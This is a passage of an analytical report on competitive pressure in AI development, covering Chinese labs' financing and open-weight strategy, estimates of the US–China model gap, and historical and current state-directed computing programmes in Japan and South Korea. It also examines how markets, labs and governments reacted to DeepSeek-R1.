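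The rise from 2% to 27% has a commercial explanation too. During the four months of fundraising, the Chinese price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most other countries. DeepSeek doubled the size of the round partway through because of chip prices and because it wanted reserves in case the AI boom ended. US rules bar American investors from Chinese AI, so DeepSeek had fewer potential investors than an American lab would. US policy may therefore have helped push DeepSeek toward Chinese state capital.

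Other start-ups depended on large technology companies much earlier. Chinese start-ups in all industries raised barely $11 billion in venture capital in the first half of 2025, aiproem reports, while American venture investors put $100 billion into AI alone. Most of the leading Chinese AI start-ups, including Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, needed backing from Alibaba, Tencent or another internet giant. These backers also compete with the companies they fund. Tencent has put 20 billion yuan into DeepSeek and develops its own Hy models, but its WeChat team chose DeepSeek's R1 for the app because it was better than Tencent's in-house model. A company like Tencent, which earns its money from apps, can accept a competitor having the best model.

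Zhipu and MiniMax have since turned to the stock market. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in 2019, and it was worth $7 billion at its January listing, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By July its value had reached about $65 billion, some 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million. Shareholders who pay that much expect very fast growth, and Zhipu's share price has already fallen because of a rival's success. Zhipu plans a second listing in Shanghai, and DeepSeek is also preparing to list in China. Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot have different histories and investors from DeepSeek, so its mix of state and private money may not be typical of them.

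### Customers, prices and a lead that changes hands

Chinese labs compete in several markets. Graylin reports in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Zhipu earns over 60% of its revenue from installing models on business customers' own systems, while MiniMax earns about 70% from selling access to developers abroad. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot, with more than 100 million daily users, competes for consumers. Zhipu's business customers may include state-owned companies, in which case some of its commercial revenue depends on the state.

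Chinese labs overtake one another quickly. CAISI considered DeepSeek's V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested as of May 2026. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the world's best open-weight model in June, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook it in July. DeepSeek followed with V4.1 Flash in September. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that by early October V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between models. A Zhipu model was third, and Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi also had models in the top ten. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a small lead means strong pressure, and for most of 2026 each Chinese lab's closest rival was another Chinese lab.

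They have also fought over price. In May 2024 DeepSeek released its V2 model at a very low price, and within weeks Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent cut their own prices. Cloud companies can withstand a price war more easily than start-ups, because a customer who comes for a cheap model may stay to rent servers. However, Huxiu's article on the American price cuts of summer 2026 described Chinese prices as rising.

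Chinese models are cheaper partly because they are weaker. Graylin says Chinese models launched around the Lunar New Year cost about a tenth as much as leading American ones. But when CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability, DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, by up to 53%, and more expensive on the other two, by up to 41%.

### Why a follower gives its models away

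Publishing a model that was expensive to train can make good business sense for a lab that is behind and short of chips. To sell access to a model, a lab has to run it for every customer, which takes up chips it could use for training. People who download an open-weight model run it on their own machines or pay a cloud company to do so, so the lab gains users it could not have served itself.

A follower also gives up less revenue than a leader would by releasing its model for free, because few customers pay a high price for the second-best model. The free model limits what the leader can charge, and the follower can still try to earn money from services built on the model, as Alibaba does with its cloud.

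Start-ups have a further incentive to publish their models because they lack capital and access to users. According to aiproem, Zhipu published strong models partly to convince Alibaba and Tencent that its team was worth funding. A typical Chinese user opens fewer than ten apps a month, compared with about 30 in the United States, so a start-up needs the owners of the big apps to adopt its model. Those owners can try an open-weight model without negotiating a license. Graylin adds that DeepSeek used openness to recruit researchers and MiniMax to attract developers.

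The drawback is that others can profit from the work. Graylin points out that the American company Cursor built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

If this explanation is right, companies that already have plenty of users should publish fewer of their models. ByteDance fits, since it has kept Doubao's main models closed. Alibaba partly fits, since it publishes many Qwen models but offered its large Qwen3-Max only as a paid service. Graylin also reports a debate inside the company about openness and revenue. Chinese labs may therefore publish less as they catch up.

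Graylin and aiproem conclude that the market, not the government, produced China's open-weight strategy. Graylin also argues for looser export controls, a position that is easier to defend if Chinese labs are ordinary companies. Still, the labs' varied motives and ByteDance's refusal to adopt the strategy are hard to reconcile with a single instruction from Beijing. City subsidies for open models added to the reasons the labs already had for releasing them.

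### Who says they want AGI

According to Brookings, Chinese AI companies discuss AGI less than American ones do, though Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, are among the exceptions. Zhipu's Zhang Peng has also described a route to AGI, so the heads of at least three major developers are exceptions. Liang repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that AGI was his aim, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

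Liang spent about 20 billion yuan of his own money and refused to give his investors votes. Someone mainly after a quick profit would have had little reason to do either, so his statements about AGI are stronger evidence of his motives than a founder's usual fundraising claims. Wu's statements are weaker evidence because he runs a company that sells cloud computing, and a belief in AGI helps to justify building more data centers. Founders who seek AGI for its own sake don't need investors or officials to motivate them, though either group could still cut off their resources.

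Liang has much less to spend than his American competitors. DeepSeek's two rounds come to about $23 billion, roughly half the cash that OpenAI expects to burn in 2026 alone. High chip prices in China widen the gap. Spent entirely on B300 servers at the October price, the $23 billion would buy about 66,000 chips, compared with more than 300,000 in most other countries. ByteDance's budget is closer to those of the American companies.

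### How far behind are the Chinese models?

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models range from a few weeks to about nine months. The lowest came after Kimi K3's release in July 2026. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute as writing that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of six to eight months. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz thought K3 was at least four months behind and probably six.

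Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests into one index. Others, including Stanford University's AI Index and Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, compare scores directly. Caixin Global (2026) summarizes the Stanford index. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, and China Daily gives a later one.

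| Estimate | Date | Method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Index of many tests | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Stanford | March 2026 | Difference in scores | 2.7% |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Nine tests, two of them not public | About 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Similar to the above | About 6 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | Difference in scores | 6% |
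| Bloomberg Intelligence | After September 2026 | Difference in scores | About 3% |
| Zhang Yaqin, Tsinghua University | October 2026 | Expert judgment | 2 to 3 months |

The percentages and the months are compatible, because a large difference in ability can produce a small difference in scores. CAISI assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. It rated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek solves half the time, but on tasks that DeepSeek solves 97% of the time, it can lead by at most three percentage points. The actual results show this pattern, with DeepSeek scoring 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% on one mathematics test but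 46% to 79% on a test of abstract reasoning.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. On the tests in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which had chosen its tests in advance, found it closer to GPT-5, released eight months earlier. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so CAISI's non-public ones are a useful check. CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, but it publishes its scores and method. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight models from any country only four months behind the best closed ones, which suggests that some of the disagreement is unrelated to nationality.

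Even a perfect score does not determine how many months a Chinese model is behind. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a Chinese model usually scores between two American ones. If the American models came out in August and November, the gap is three months longer when measured from the August release. Fitting a smooth line through all the releases avoids this choice, though it can miss a sudden change. The gap also depends on when it is measured, and is smallest just after a strong Chinese release.

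The gap also varies by kind of work. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for general ability in July. But in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 hacking tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

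The tests that are hardest to prepare for suggest that Chinese models trailed American ones by roughly half a year in mid-2026, and by much less on routine tasks. The gap may not keep shrinking. Ahmed (2026) warned in November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that it could reach nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on copying from American models. Six months is a long time for a company that needs the best model, but a customer who wants cheap software for routine work may not notice it.

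### Private companies under the party-state

DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan with almost no state money, so it could probably replace at least some of its state investors if they left, but private investors can't grant official permission. Graylin notes that the government reviews models before their public release and has pushed leading labs to adapt them to Chinese chips first. Companies also need approval to buy Nvidia's H200 chips.

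These demands can work against commercial pressure. Chinese chips use different software systems, so developers have to spend extra time adapting their models, as Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily. A lab that wants to answer Moonshot's latest release quickly may therefore have to delay its own because of Beijing's chip policy. In that case, the state slows down a race driven by the market, contrary to the common view.

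The common view is more accurate about who could change the course of the race. Officials decide which chips DeepSeek may buy and whether it may release its next model, so Liang has to heed them even though he can ignore his shareholders.

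## What happened when democracies directed computing races themselves?

Democratic governments have also chosen a computing goal and organized companies around it. Japan's trade ministry did so in 1982 with the Fifth Generation Computer project, a ten-year plan to build a new kind of computer for AI. The machines worked, but there was no market for them. The United States, Britain and the European Community had launched research programs in response to the project long before that was clear.

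### A ministry plans the next computer

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had helped build up the country's steel, car and consumer electronics industries, but in computing, Japanese companies had mostly followed American and British designs. MITI wanted them to lead, and to answer the complaint that Japan used foreign research without contributing any. In 1979 it commissioned a three-year study with companies and universities, and in October 1981 the planners presented their ideas at an international conference in Tokyo.

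The first four generations of computers used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. The fifth would use logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules instead of step-by-step instructions. One rule might be that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. To find out whether Ann is Carl's grandparent, the computer looks for a chain of facts and rules that proves it.

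Each step in such a proof is one logical inference. A typical workstation of the time performed about 100,000 a second, and the planners wanted between 100 million and 1 billion. No single processor could run nearly that fast, so they decided to have many processors work on parts of a problem in parallel.

In 1982 the government and several computer companies founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to do the work. More than 100 researchers came on loan from computer companies such as Fujitsu, telephone companies and national laboratories. The plan allowed three years for basic research, four for building the parts and three for a complete prototype. The work cost a little under ¥57 billion (about $320 million), including a follow-on project that ended in 1994. IBM spent more than six times as much on research and development in 1982 alone.

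### A working machine without a market

ICOT built five models of its parallel computer, a database system, a legal reasoning program and a theorem prover. ICOT's own account, *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, calls the computer and its operating system the fastest symbol-processing machine in the world. Few others were trying to build such machines, but the project clearly did not fail for lack of working hardware.

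The main problem was that ordinary chips improved faster than the planners had expected. Companies such as Intel and Sun Microsystems sold general-purpose machines in large numbers and could afford to improve them constantly. These machines soon outperformed specialized workstations and could also run everything else a customer needed. Meanwhile, graphical interfaces and the internet changed what customers wanted, and ICOT's plan included neither.

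ICOT's choice of software also went wrong. In ordinary logic programming, a computer that reaches a dead end goes back and tries another rule. This is hard to coordinate across many processors, so its language made the computer commit to one rule whose conditions were met and drop the alternatives. Programs ran well in parallel, but they lost the automatic search for a proof, which had been much of the reason for using logic.

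The companies had little at stake in the result. Each year, the project cost less than 1% of what Japan's electronics and communications industry spent on research and development. A company that lent ICOT a few engineers for three years could learn something even if the computer never sold. In 1992 MITI offered ICOT's software free to anyone, including foreigners, which it would hardly have done if Japanese companies had been eager to sell it.

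Some evaluators blame the way MITI organized the research. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* argues that nobody can plan ten years of basic research in advance, with fixed phases, milestones and hardware. ICOT's account describes a more flexible process, in which researchers made detailed plans at the end of each stage and the budget depended on what they had achieved. Both descriptions may be accurate. Researchers could change the details, but an institute founded to build parallel logic machines could hardly switch to ordinary chips halfway through.

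*Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* (Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya, 1997) uses the project to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of having a publicly supported consortium of government and industry do basic research. The project's advantages were mostly about people. According to *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, Japanese researchers became much better connected abroad, and staff took research experience back to their companies. These benefits were real, but other governments had been alarmed in 1981 for different reasons.

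### The alarm abroad

According to Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, the government delegations at the Tokyo conference concluded that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organizing industrial research and that the project could make it the world leader in computer products. ICOT did not yet exist, but Japan's earlier success with cars and electronics made the second conclusion believable.

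In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned Americans that Japan might take over the computer industry and called for a national response. Feigenbaum had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to problems, and had co-founded companies that sold them. He may have been sincere, but he stood to gain if the government agreed with him. The book is an early account of AI as a race between countries, and its foreign rival, Japan, was a democracy and a military ally of the United States.

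The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing program the same year. The program cost $1 billion over ten years and paid for faster computers and chips, as well as three military applications. *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists these as an assistant for Air Force pilots, battle management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army. DARPA went ahead even though some computer scientists objected that AI was too unreliable for weapons and military decisions.

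Japan's project was the usual public reason for Strategic Computing, but not the only reason for it. In *Strategic Computing* (2002), their history of the program, Roland and Shiman write that its founder, Robert Kahn, conceived it as "a source of patronage for his professional family", meaning fellow researchers. Kahn had his own reasons to want money for the field, and race pressure from Japan made it easier to get. It is therefore difficult to say how much of the billion dollars DARPA would have spent without Japan's project.

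According to *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, the program produced mixed results, perhaps because many of its goals were ahead of their time. In the late 1980s a new head of DARPA's computing office sharply cut AI funding.

Several American computer and chip makers also responded by setting up the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in Austin, Texas, to do research together. In 1984 Congress reduced the antitrust risks of such cooperation. A foreign government's plan had led competitors to share research, so pressure from a rival state can weaken competition among firms at home.

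Japan invited Britain to join its project, and a British delegation of officials, academics and business people went to Tokyo in October 1981 to explore the idea. But Britain's main computer maker, ICL, was already negotiating with Fujitsu to ensure its survival, and those talks suggested that cooperation would be possible only in a few narrow areas. Britain started the Alvey program instead. The European Commission founded ESPRIT, which paid companies and universities in different countries to work together. Three European computer makers opened a joint research center in Munich, and in Sweden the telephone equipment maker Ericsson and the state telephone company helped found a similar institute in 1985.

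| Program | Period | Approximate cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–1994, with follow-on | $320 million | Working parallel computers, no market |
| Strategic Computing, United States | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | Mixed; many goals came too early |
| MCC, United States | From 1983 | Paid by member companies | Shared research, few products |
| Alvey, Britain | 1984–1990 | £350 million, partly from industry | Closer links between companies and universities |
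| ESPRIT, European Community | From 1984 | $5.6 billion | Research partnerships across borders |

The American program cost about three times as much as the Japanese project, and ESPRIT about 17 times as much. The comparison is rough because ESPRIT covered most of information technology and ran for longer. Still, the governments that responded did more than match Japan's spending.

European governments may have got something useful for their money. Treleaven reports that companies and universities in Europe had very little contact before 1981, even within one country. Afterwards, University College London worked more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company. Treleaven was sympathetic to the Japanese project, as his title suggests. European governments could also have paid for such partnerships at any time, but they did so only after Japan's plan alarmed them.

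### Why the chip project worked

MITI's reputation rested partly on an earlier, much more successful project. From 1976 to 1980 the ministry organized research on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), the technology for putting many thousands of transistors on one chip. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba took part. The project cost about ¥70 billion. The government paid around ¥30 billion, and the companies paid the rest. By the early 1980s Japanese companies led the world market for memory chips.

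Everyone involved knew that a better memory chip would store more data at a lower price, and computer makers were already waiting to buy it. The five companies also expected IBM to use much denser chips in its next computers, so they could not delay. They worked together on shared problems, such as printing finer patterns on silicon, and then designed and sold competing products. ICOT, by contrast, had to invent a product, find a use for it and persuade companies to sell it.

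The companies' eagerness also makes it harder to credit the government with the VLSI project's success. They would have worked on denser chips anyway, and MITI may have sped them up by only a year or two. Later projects did not repeat that success. Yasunaga and Manabe (2003), in *A Historical Comparative Study on Government-Funded R&D Projects*, compare the VLSI project with two others that the Japanese government funded in the 1990s and 2000s, when Japan's share of the world chip market was shrinking.

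The VLSI project also provoked a response, but a slower one. American chip makers and the Defense Department founded Sematech, a research consortium, in 1987, only after Japanese competitors had taken much of the American companies' memory business. Responses to the Fifth Generation project began within two years, before ICOT had a product to show. An announcement was enough to start a race over AI, which is a reason to expect strong reactions to national AI plans today, whatever their quality. Musk forwarded an article about China's 2017 plan to OpenAI's founders when it was a day old and nobody could have known whether the plan would work.

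### Japan tries again

MITI became the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) in 2001. Since February 2024, METI has helped Japanese developers pay for compute through its GENIAC program, which is now supporting 16 projects in its fourth round.

Japan's largest AI bet is on Noetra, a company led by SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. METI chose it in June 2026 to develop a national AI model for robots. Noetra will get ¥387.3 billion ($2.4 billion) this fiscal year and about ¥1 trillion ($6.1 billion) over five years, according to Asia Times. This year's subsidy alone is nearly seven times the total cost of the Fifth Generation project, without adjusting for inflation. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) reports that later payments depend on progress. ICOT described its own budget the same way.

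Like ICOT, Noetra also has engineers on loan from companies and a timetable with fixed stages. It plans to build a reasoning model first, then a model that handles text, images, video and audio by fiscal 2028, and one that understands physical spaces by fiscal 2030. But it avoids two of ICOT's mistakes. It will use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips instead of designing its own computer, and 44 companies and organizations have invested their own money in it. The participants include all five companies from the VLSI project and robot makers such as Fanuc and Yaskawa, which could use the model in their products.

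The target is less clear than it was for memory chips. A robot that can work in any factory or care home would certainly find buyers, but nobody yet knows which kind of model it needs. If American or Chinese developers meet that need first with general-purpose models, they could overtake Noetra as Intel and Sun overtook ICOT. They have plenty of time to do so, because Noetra's new data center will not open until June 2028.

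Accounts differ on whether Japan is racing. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) wants to help the country catch up with the United States and China, according to *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*. Hironobu Tamba, chief executive of the robot AI startup Noetra, calls his company a "last chance" for Japan (Stan, 2026). Yet Noetra does not aim to compete with OpenAI on general-purpose models, and METI's minister, Ryosei Akazawa, wants it to use data from Japanese factories, disaster response and elderly care.

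Another reason Tamba has given is that a factory may have to stop if a foreign model controls its production line and the model's home country suddenly restricts its use. This fear of dependence would remain even if Japan finished years after everyone else. It was a reasonable fear in a month when the US government abruptly withdrew two of Anthropic's models.

### South Korea's elimination contest

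South Korea's government has organized a race among its own developers. In June 2025 it launched a contest to build a national AI model that performs at least 95% as well as the leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. It chose five teams and planned to eliminate them in stages until two remained. Teams still in the contest get chips, and in the current stage each team's share is worth about 40 billion won ($30 million) for six months.

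By August 2026 four teams were left. The science ministry then eliminated the start-up Motif Technologies and kept the teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, as reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). Motif had scored 47 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several AI tests, while the other teams had scored 37, 35 and 31, according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026).

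The team with the best test results could lose because tests were only part of the score. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, experts' opinions for 35 and users' opinions for 25, as 안 (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*. The index made up only 25 of the 40 benchmark points, so if the ministry converted scores proportionally, Motif's 16-point lead over the weakest team on the index was worth just four points in the contest. The best and worst teams were five points apart in the user ratings, and the ministry said Motif's model was less usable than the others.

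In this contest, the pressure comes from rival Korean firms but reaches developers through the state. A team that comes last once loses its publicly funded chips. That is harsher than an ordinary market, where a lab whose model is weaker for a few months keeps many of its customers. Developers therefore have a strong reason to hurry and to work on whatever the judges measure.

After Anthropic, a private American company, presented a preview of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, Korean officials concluded that their original target was no longer adequate. In October they announced a second project, worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), to build a frontier model from March 2027. The money would buy 10,000 Nvidia chips and training data, and participating companies would have to match it. OpenAI expects to use up as much cash as the government's share in about a month. *Korea to launch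 $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the project aims to compete with the best Chinese open-source models.

Here, race pressure from a foreign firm reached Korean developers through their own government. The companies also contributed to the pressure, as vice minister Ryu Je-myung said the contestants had told the ministry that they would need such a project to compete at the frontier. The government also plans to take shares in the venture so that the public can benefit from any profits, which would give the state a direct financial interest in the developer's success.

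Critics doubt that Korea needs both projects. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model if it succeeds, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the first project was already supposed to produce a frontier model, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different." The government set its target as a percentage of the leading model's performance, so how fast Korean labs must improve depends on how fast foreign labs do.

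South Korea uses subsidized compute, state investment and targets based on foreign competitors, as China does, but without a ruling party like China's. Its democracy gives people more opportunity to object. Motif formally challenged its elimination from the contest and asked the ministry to publish detailed scores, though it was not readmitted. Parliament has to pass the 2027 budget before the ministry can choose a developer for the frontier project, according to 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026). But the critics quoted in the Korean press want clearer goals and less duplication, and none is asking the government to slow down. On December 1 the financial regulator said that a separate public-private fund would invest more than 10 trillion won ($7.55 billion) in AI-related industries in 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related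 sectors* (2026).

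## What did the reaction to DeepSeek-R1 show?

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose founder was then funding it himself, released R1 on January 20, 2025. By the end of the month, investors, rival labs and the US president had all responded. R1 caused far more alarm in the United States than an American model caused in South Korea in 2026, when it led that country to change its AI plans. Because no American company or official had any say in R1's release, the reaction is a rough natural test of what prompts them to act.

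If race pressure in the United States is mainly commercial, companies and investors should have responded to DeepSeek-R1 quickly, and their response should have concerned prices and products. If the pressure mainly reflects rivalry between states, governments should have responded with export controls, budgets and orders. The kind of response is better evidence than its speed, because even an alarmed government needs time to draft a rule.

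### A week's delay

R1 is an open-weight model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). But DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (pieces of words), while OpenAI charged $60. DeepSeek also said that training R1's base model cost $5.6 million, compared with an outside estimate of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. DeepSeek's figure left out the cost of earlier research, and some analysts doubted it.

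DeepSeek had published that figure in late December, but American investors took a month to react. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky*, a 2026 paper, dates the peak of public attention to January 27, by which time DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US store. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day, reducing its market value by about $590 billion. Fortune (2025) reports that shares of Oracle, a main investor in the new $500 billion Stargate data center project, fell roughly 15%.

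Investors reasoned that if a lab could train a strong model so cheaply, the industry would need fewer chips. Their reaction was commercial, but it gave the labs a reason to spend less rather than to hurry.

| Date (2025) | Event | Older than R1? |
|---|---|---|
| January 13 | Biden administration announces worldwide limits on chip exports | Yes |
| January 20 | DeepSeek releases R1; Trump repeals Biden's AI order | The repeal was a campaign promise |
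| January 21 | OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announce Stargate | Yes |
| January 23 | Trump orders an AI action plan | Almost certainly |
| January 27 | Nvidia falls 17%; Altman and Trump respond to R1 | No |
| January 29 | Alibaba releases Qwen2.5-Max | The model, but perhaps not the date |
| January 31 | OpenAI releases o3-mini | Yes |
| April | Washington restricts sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | The idea, but not the decision |
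| August 5 | OpenAI releases open-weight models | Probably not |

### What the American labs did

On January 27 Altman wrote on X that R1 was impressive, that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Lab heads rarely admit so openly that a rival has made their lab speed up. He wrote about a competitor and its prices, and did not mention China.

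It is less clear that OpenAI kept the promise. Four days later it released o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model, which *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) describes as a response to DeepSeek. But OpenAI had previewed o3-mini in December, and on January 17, three days before R1 came out, Altman wrote that it would be released in about two weeks, and it was. R1 more plausibly affected the terms on which OpenAI sold its models. OpenAI cut prices twice within days, according to Mercer and colleagues, and in February it began to show users more of its models' reasoning, as R1 had done from the start.

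Fortune (2025) reported that Meta set up four "war rooms" of engineers to study DeepSeek's methods and respond to them. Meta had been giving away its Llama models for two years when DeepSeek released a better model for free. Meta's shareholders were not worried, since its shares rose 1.9% on the day Nvidia's fell 17%. The pressure on Meta's engineers must have come from the rival model itself, or from managers who feared losing developers to it.

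The big technology companies did not cut their spending either, as KrASIA's *DeepSeek’s open-source AI roils markets, sending tech stocks into a tailspin* noted at the time. In early February Alphabet announced capital spending of about $75 billion for 2025, up from about $52 billion the year before, and Amazon planned about $100 billion. Companies need months to prepare such budgets, so the figures don't show that R1 made anyone spend more, only that Nvidia's customers did not cut back after its record one-day loss. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Taboga explains this with the Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of a resource rises when it becomes cheaper to use.

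OpenAI's most direct answer to R1 was to release its own open-weight models on August 5, more than six months later. Altman had postponed the release in July for additional safety tests, which suggests that R1 had not simply made OpenAI less careful. But OpenAI had good reason to be more cautious than usual, because it could not withdraw an open-weight model once people had downloaded it.

### Winners and losers on the stock market

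Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share price. They use the share's usual relationship with the wider market to predict its return without the news, then subtract that prediction from its actual return. The difference is called the abnormal return.

*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary draft, applies this method to American companies. Zhao treats a company as a likely adopter if its managers mentioned generative AI on an earnings call in 2023 or 2024, and examines AI providers and their hardware suppliers separately. *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch* (Li) studies Chinese companies in the AI business.

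| Study | Sample | Window | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao | 3,474 US companies, 733 of them likely adopters | January 21–28 | Likely adopters 1.2 points above the rest |
| Zhao | US AI providers and hardware suppliers | January 21–28 | −4.6% |
| Li | 152 Chinese AI stocks | Release day and next 10 trading days | +5.9%, or +1.1% with another benchmark |
| Li | The same stocks | Release day and next 20 trading days | +3.6%, or −4.2% with another benchmark |

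The likely adopters gained about $200 billion in total, roughly a third of what Nvidia lost in a day. Gains were larger for companies that were short of money or had secrets to protect, which fits Zhao's explanation that adopters benefited from a free model they could run on their own machines.

The gain also appears in a window that starts on January 24, after investors had had time to absorb the news of Stargate. This makes Stargate a less likely explanation for the gain, even though its backers announced it on the first day of Zhao's main window. Zhao found no such gain for companies that had talked about tariffs instead of AI.

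The stock market reaction is good evidence about the expected demand for chips, but hardly any about pressure on the frontier labs. Zhao's group of losers includes only seven large AI providers, one of them Nvidia; the rest are computer and electronics companies. Taboga's unadjusted figures for January 27 show Alphabet falling 4.2% and Microsoft 2.1%, while Amazon and Meta rose slightly. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares.

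Such a fall was also unusual. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines 29 release dates of frontier models and finds that the companies most exposed to AI usually have higher stock returns than others around those dates. Investors seem to treat most new models as good news for the industry, including the developer's competitors.

Li's results are less reliable. The 20-day result changes from a gain to a loss when Li compares the stocks with an index that includes more small companies. Li also appears to count each trading day for each company as a separate observation, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Still, Chinese suppliers of computing power gained about 15% over the 10-day window while American chip makers lost value. If R1 had only meant that AI needed less compute, the Chinese suppliers should have fallen too. Investors may have expected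 Chinese companies to run DeepSeek's models on domestic hardware, or Beijing to support the suppliers. The share prices are consistent with either explanation.

### Washington's plans were older than R1

On the day of the sell-off, Trump said that R1 "should be a wake-up call for our industries". He urged companies to compete and added that cheaper AI would be a good thing. He did not announce any funding, rules or orders.

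Most of what the US government did that month cannot have been a response to R1. Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal Biden's order, which made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. If American labs became less cautious in 2025, the repeal might explain it as well as R1 does. Stargate had also raised expectations for data centers only days before share prices fell on January 27, so part of the fall may just have reversed that enthusiasm.

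Over the next six months, Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, dropped Biden's wider export rule, announced that H20 sales could resume, and published the action plan that Trump had ordered before the sell-off. Measures of this kind would be expected from rivalry between states, but these both tightened and loosened export controls, and none ordered an American lab to release a model sooner. R1 may have contributed to the H20 restriction, though officials under Biden had already discussed limiting that chip.

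Some governments responded by restricting DeepSeek's products. Australia prohibited them on federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction in July. In June 2025, members of both American parties proposed a law to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, but Congress had not passed it by August 2026. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department also considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have cut off Americans without a license from the labs' technology. A ban on a Chinese product protects data and may protect American sales, but it gives American labs no reason to hurry and may give them a little more time.

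### A competitor that is also Chinese

American companies quickly changed their prices and products in response, as the commercial account predicts. But a lab that feared China as a state might have done the same, because it would also want to stay ahead of DeepSeek and keep developers from building on DeepSeek's models. OpenAI's open-weight release fits both accounts especially well. OpenAI was responding to a competitor that was winning over developers, and Altman also presented the release as an American alternative based on democratic values.

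Responses to rivals from the same country help to separate commercial pressure from fear of a foreign state. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max on January 29, the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday, and compared it with DeepSeek's V3 model. According to Zhao, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent also cut prices in the following weeks. Fear of a foreign state cannot explain why Chinese companies hurried to respond to a Chinese lab. Google had also reorganized its AI research after OpenAI, another American company, released ChatGPT. Labs respond to domestic rivals in much the same way, so R1 would probably have led to price cuts and war rooms even if a lab in California had released it.

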